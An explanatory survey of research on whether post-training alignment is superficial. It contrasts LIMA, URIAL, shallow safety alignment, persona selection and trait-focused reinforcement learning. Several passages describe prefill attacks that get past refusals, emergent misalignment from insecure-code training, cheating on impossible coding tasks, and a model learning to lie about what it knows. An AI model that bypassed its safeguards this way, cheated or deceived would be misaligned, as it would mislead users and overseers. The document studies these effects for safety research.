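Qi and colleagues call their work closely related to LIMA's hypothesis. They also note that Lin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern outside safety. In their view, Lin and colleagues mainly used the pattern to ask whether fine-tuning is necessary, while Qi and colleagues connect it to attacks and defences.

| | LIMA | URIAL's token comparison | Shallow safety alignment |
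|---|---|---|---|
| Main measurement | Preference votes between whole answers | Ranks of the aligned model's tokens in the base model's predictions | Divergence between the two models at each position |
| Text examined | Answers to mostly ordinary requests | The aligned model's own answers | Harmful answers that the aligned model would rarely write |
| Central claim | Pretraining supplies almost all knowledge and capabilities, and alignment teaches a format | Alignment mainly changes stylistic tokens | Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens |
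| View of the shallowness | A reason why little data is enough | A reason to try prompts instead of tuning | A defect that better training can reduce |

When an aligned model and its base model agree late in a response, the meaning of that agreement depends on the text. In a useful answer, it suggests that the base model already had the relevant knowledge. If they agree in the middle of a harmful answer, safety training has failed to affect the aligned model's predictions at that point. Counting token shifts on the aligned model's own refusals would miss this problem, because the refusals don't contain the harmful text.

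Either claim can also be true of a model when the other is false. A model could draw all its knowledge from pretraining and still be able to refuse at any point in a response, which would fit LIMA's claim about knowledge and count as deep safety alignment. Another model could learn a great deal of chemistry in post-training but stop refusing after a five-token prefill.

The amount of data is a separate matter from depth, because even a small dataset can have more than a shallow effect. LIMA needed 1,000 examples to make a chat assistant, and Qi and colleagues needed only 256 harmful requests to extend safety training well past the opening of a response. Their model already had extensive safety training, so 256 examples might not be enough from scratch.

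These claims are easy to confuse because papers use the terms differently. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "shallow alignment hypothesis" for the broader idea that some post-training changes refusals more readily than knowledge or reasoning. It abbreviates this to SAH, which usually stands for LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla et al., 2026) uses "shallow" for refusals that involve no deep reasoning about the request, which can fail when a user disguises harmful intent. This is a problem with how the model understands the prompt, and it could occur even if the model's refusals were robust to prefilling.

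### Retraining only the final layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* connects the two ideas by measuring how much of alignment a simple change to the base model can reproduce. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and its final layer converts these into a score for each possible next token. The researchers froze everything before that layer in Llama-2 base models and trained it to match the official chat version's next-token distributions. They defined whatever the layer could learn this way as superficial.

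The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | School maths problems solved | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base with URIAL | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Base with LIMA-style tuning | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base with retrained final layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Official chat version | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

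The retrained layer reproduced the whole measured gain in safety, but only 53% of the gain in mathematics for this model and 62% for the 13-billion-parameter version. It also removed nearly all the divergence from the chat model over about the first ten tokens, where the two original models differed most, but matched the chat model less well at later positions. For these models, the change in the first tokens was therefore largely superficial in the paper's sense as well as shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense.

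The safety result shows that a simple change can produce ordinary refusals, but it is little evidence of how robust they are. The harmful questions used for training and testing came from the same benchmark, and the test questions were asked plainly, without prefilling or other attacks. The change also wasn't tiny, since the final layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights.

LIMA-style tuning raised the 7B model's rate of harmful answers, probably because so few of LIMA's examples are refusals. URIAL, whose short prompt includes a refusal, lowered the rate sharply. A model can evidently learn the format of a good assistant's answers without learning when to refuse. The style of the training data can also affect safety more directly. Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that fine-tuning on a particular style makes models more vulnerable to harmful requests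 in that style, and that a small amount of safety data in the same style helps prevent this.

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) adapts LIMA's idea to safety alone, proposing that safety training teaches a model an implicit choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it. Li and Kim identified only about 1.3–1.4% of the model's units as critical to safety. Their claim concerns the size of the mechanism, while Qi and colleagues' claim concerns where in a response it acts. A small group of units could in principle work at every position. Their later paper, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025), argues that existing methods wrongly assume a model will pick up the necessary safety reasoning implicitly, and proposes providing an explicit signal instead.

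The part of the mathematics gain still missing after the final layer is retrained looks different from a missing refusal. In one problem, a customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. The base model added up the wrong prices. With its final layer retrained, it worked step by step and found all three amounts, but gave their total as $894. The chat version gave the correct total, $694.

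## Does post-training change what a model can do or is disposed to do?

A capability, such as adding three prices correctly, is something a model can do under some prompt or after modest further training. A disposition, such as refusing dangerous requests, is something a model tends to do across situations, including ones its training did not cover. Many people infer from LIMA, URIAL and the work on shallow safety alignment that post-training changes little of either, but each claim needs its own argument.

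The argument about capability runs as follows:

1. A thousand examples, or a prompt of about a thousand tokens, can turn a base model into a good chat assistant.
2. At most positions in an aligned model's answers, the base model ranks the same token first.
3. Training that needs so little data and shifts so few tokens cannot add much knowledge or skill.
4. So post-training leaves a model's capabilities almost unchanged.

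The argument about disposition has different premises:

1. Safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a response, and a short prefill gets past it.
2. A real change of disposition would show throughout a response.
3. So post-training leaves a model's dispositions roughly as pretraining made them.

The observations behind both arguments are fairly solid, at least for chat models from 2023 and 2024. The problem is the inference that a small visible change means a small change in the model. The token-swapping experiments have already weakened that inference for capability, since changing about 4% of tokens tripled a base model's math score.

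### Little data and unchanged capability

Learning a format takes a different amount of data from learning a skill. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering, using growing sets of up to several thousand examples per task. Accuracy rose roughly as $D^{1/b}$, where *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 4, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.8.

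The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as LIMA's hypothesis predicts. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of the task they were testing. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's grading prompt.

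| Test | Accuracy with LIMA's data | Accuracy with task data | LIMA version preferred | Task version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA (multi-step questions) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that solved less than a third as many problems as the other. A model can therefore learn to sound like a good assistant and still be bad at mathematics. The judge's preferences did follow accuracy on the multi-step questions, so such comparisons are not always misleading.

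This is strong evidence against generalizing LIMA's result from chat to all other tasks. It is weaker evidence that the extra examples created a skill, because a thousand worked problems are far too few to teach a model arithmetic and English from nothing. Much of the 46.5% must therefore depend on pretraining.

Another experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate what a model can do from what it is disposed to do. They asked Llama-3-8B about 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended, and it answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained no recent news, it answered 32% correctly. The fine-tuning could not have supplied those answers, so the model was either guessing better or using knowledge it already had. They also report that models with this training were better at absorbing and using new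 facts, which makes it hard to argue that all knowledge comes from pretraining.

### Measuring adaptation by program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the critics take the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best score. Their own definition makes the target score explicit. Suppose a friend already has a base model's weights, and you want to send a program that makes the model score at least 78% on school mathematics. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or some additional weights. The complexity of the task, given that model, is the length of the shortest program that works:

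$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\geq\delta\}$$

Here *T* is the task, *δ* is the target score, *θ* is the model's weights and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use them. The hypothesis is that many useful tasks would need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately don't specify how short the program must be.

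In one study, a 151-kilobyte program, about the size of an image, brought the base model Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and a 545-byte program brought it to 72.2%. Without such programs, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. These lengths are upper limits on the shortest program that reaches each score, because no general procedure can find the shortest one.

The measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it, so even a short program may be hard to find. Longer programs did little to raise Olmo3-32B's score above 78.4%, and the researchers suggest that reaching the highest scores may take considerably more information. This fits the finding that reasoning keeps improving with more data.

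Comparing models at different stages of training both supports and limits the hypothesis. Pretraining clearly made the good scores possible, since no program the team tried got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K with random weights, while the best reached 67.6% with pretrained weights.

But some of those scores required large programs. The base version of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score of 58.4%. That is roughly the size of the whole model at two bytes per parameter, so it's hard to call the adaptation superficial. Olmo3-7B needed about 625 kilobytes for its best GSM8K score and 3 megabytes for its best score on following instructions.

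After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to either model, and SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose to 82.8%. Post-training had evidently stored in the weights what a long program would otherwise have to provide. Some of the effect may come from familiarity with the benchmarks, because the developers had included the training questions for both in post-training.

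### Eliciting a capability or creating one

Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training can draw mostly on existing abilities and still be far from superficial. He compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car, which teams make much faster during a season by improving everything else. Similarly, better post-training raised the average score of the open model OLMoE Instruct from 35 to 48 while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

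Lambert's best evidence for elicitation is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can outperform supervised training on millions of examples. Yet Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because a base model trained this way learns to reason at length and then improves on a wide range of reasoning tests. This change goes well beyond format, even if the base model already had the underlying abilities.

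Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make the distinction more exact by defining a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours inside this set more reliable, while creation enlarges the set. Both SFT and reinforcement learning can do either, depending on where the examples or attempts come from.

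Their analysis also shows why a large gain in score is not enough to establish creation. When reinforcement learning penalizes departures from the base model, the ideal result is

$$q(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability for a response, *R* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and *β* is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would then succeed about 96% of the time, purely by reweighting answers it could already give. If it had succeeded once in a trillion attempts, it would still almost never succeed.

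Researchers sample a base model many times to see whether it could already produce the answers before post-training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews evidence on both sides of this question. In some experiments, base models given enough attempts catch up with their post-trained versions. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) takes such results as a sign that current reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at finding solutions the base model can already reach.

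Two other results from 2026 suggest that post-training can create new abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found, in a controlled setting, that the base model almost never produced complete solutions to the hardest problems, even in 1,024 attempts, but reliably produced them within 16 after reinforcement learning. *KARL* (2026) reports a research agent that did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. The first result is much more convincing, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail sixteen times in a row, so sixteen attempts can easily miss an ability the base model already has.

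Any test of whether post-training adds a capability has to specify a computing budget. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a capability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem in any number of attempts. Taken literally, that standard is nearly impossible to meet, since a model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any solution by luck. Li and Liu's practical limit avoids this problem, but the answer then depends on how much computing is allowed.

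Qu argues that the answer also depends on the base model's starting point, and tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Some could reliably carry out each step but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. After supervised training on a modest number of examples that combined the steps, reinforcement learning brought large gains. The main weakness in the argument that post-training leaves capability unchanged is therefore that a model can perform every step of a task without being able to combine them.

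### Shallow safety training and unchanged disposition

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model with almost any goals produce a chosen sentence, which is a good initial reason to doubt that light alignment training changes a model's dispositions. A model trained to declare that it would never harm anyone may learn only to write that declaration when asked. On this view, a model's conduct in long and difficult tasks will come mainly from the training that made it good at such tasks.

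This is a reason to distrust a small amount of training on outputs. It doesn't support the conclusion that post-training in general leaves dispositions unchanged, because post-training also includes large-scale reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. If the sceptics are right, that reinforcement learning might give a model strong tendencies that nobody chose.

Hu and colleagues tested their claim that refusals involve no deep reasoning by disabling some attention heads, the small components that move information between tokens. They ranked the heads by how well their activity separated correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions, then disabled the top 10% in the first 11 layers. Llama-2-7B's reasoning accuracy fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but its rate of safe responses fell only from 100% to 99.6%. Two other Llama models showed the same pattern.

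Refusal in these models evidently doesn't depend on the same mechanisms as common-sense reasoning. But the harmful requests were blunt and the harmless ones were ordinary factual questions, so telling them apart required little reasoning. The experiment also had no base model for comparison. And a tendency can be real without any reasoning behind it, like a person's flinch from a hot stove.

On another view, a small change in training can have large effects. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A slight change in how the model represents this character could therefore affect its behaviour everywhere.

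Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad and unwelcome effects. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests may later express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious or careless, so the training makes the Assistant more like such a person. Models trained on the same code do not acquire these broader dispositions if the prompts explicitly request insecure code.

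The persona selection model also gives another explanation for the effect of prefilling. A response that opens with "Sure, here's how" is evidence that the character is complying, so the language model continues as a compliant character would. The harmful continuation may be the most likely continuation of text that someone else began, and need not reflect the model's true disposition.

Post-training can change a model's predictions outside the Assistant's replies, in settings quite unlike the chats it trained on. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning plan 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model usually gave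 the two results about equal probability.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their model explains AI behaviour. Outside a chat format, post-trained models often continue text much as base models do. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the post-trained model, though some of these concerned refusals. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training could eventually produce goals that don't belong to any character learned in pretraining.

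In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested more directly whether training on good conduct carries over to new situations. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training without this data. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

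In a stricter test, the special conversations concerned only health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When the team kept the multi-topic conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, it found no significant improvement. The gains therefore depended more on what the training rewarded than on the topics of the conversations.

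The change also partly resisted attempts to undo it. Across five health evaluations, an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser cut the comparison model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. The two models responded equally well to an instruction to be a careful adviser. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model also kept more of its good behaviour on other subjects. However, the fine-tuning test compared it with a model from before reinforcement learning, so the protection might come from heavy reinforcement learning of any kind.

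This is the best evidence here that post-training changes dispositions, because it measures behavior in situations the training did not cover. One limit is that the trait-trained model refused more often, though it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations in cases where neither model refused. Another is that the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations drawn from real use. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of SFT may bring out a character only shallowly, while reinforcement learning of this kind may entrench it.

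*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) poses a more specific challenge to the premise that a real change would show throughout a response. The researchers prefilled chat models with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text, and most models' refusals collapsed, as Qi and colleagues' work would predict. But when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, well-aligned models usually began to refuse. With the marker inserted, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens, compared with less than 25% after only 100 tokens without it.

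A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity at the inserted marker could separate harmful from harmless responses with over 99.5% accuracy, much better than one reading the last ordinary token. After the team fine-tuned Gemma-2 on harmful text, the classifier still caught about 90% of harmful responses. The model's internal activity could therefore clearly indicate that a response was harmful even when its next words gave no sign of it.

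That signal is not yet a disposition to avoid harm, just as a swindler can know that fraud is illegal and still commit it. Zhang and colleagues compared chat models with and without their defence, so the signal may date from pretraining. The revived refusals are better evidence of a disposition, because they show a tendency that the ordinary continuation had hidden. They also fit the finding that safety training is shallow, since the marker in effect gives the model a new first token.

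A next-token distribution describes what a model would write after one text. A disposition is a pattern across many situations, so models with different dispositions can have the same distribution after a given text. Marks and colleagues describe a model that developers train to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a character who knows and lies, or one whose knowledge stops in 2020. Both characters would write the same tokens, "I don't know", but the model would have learned to deceive only in the first case. The difference might appear only when someone asks about something else.
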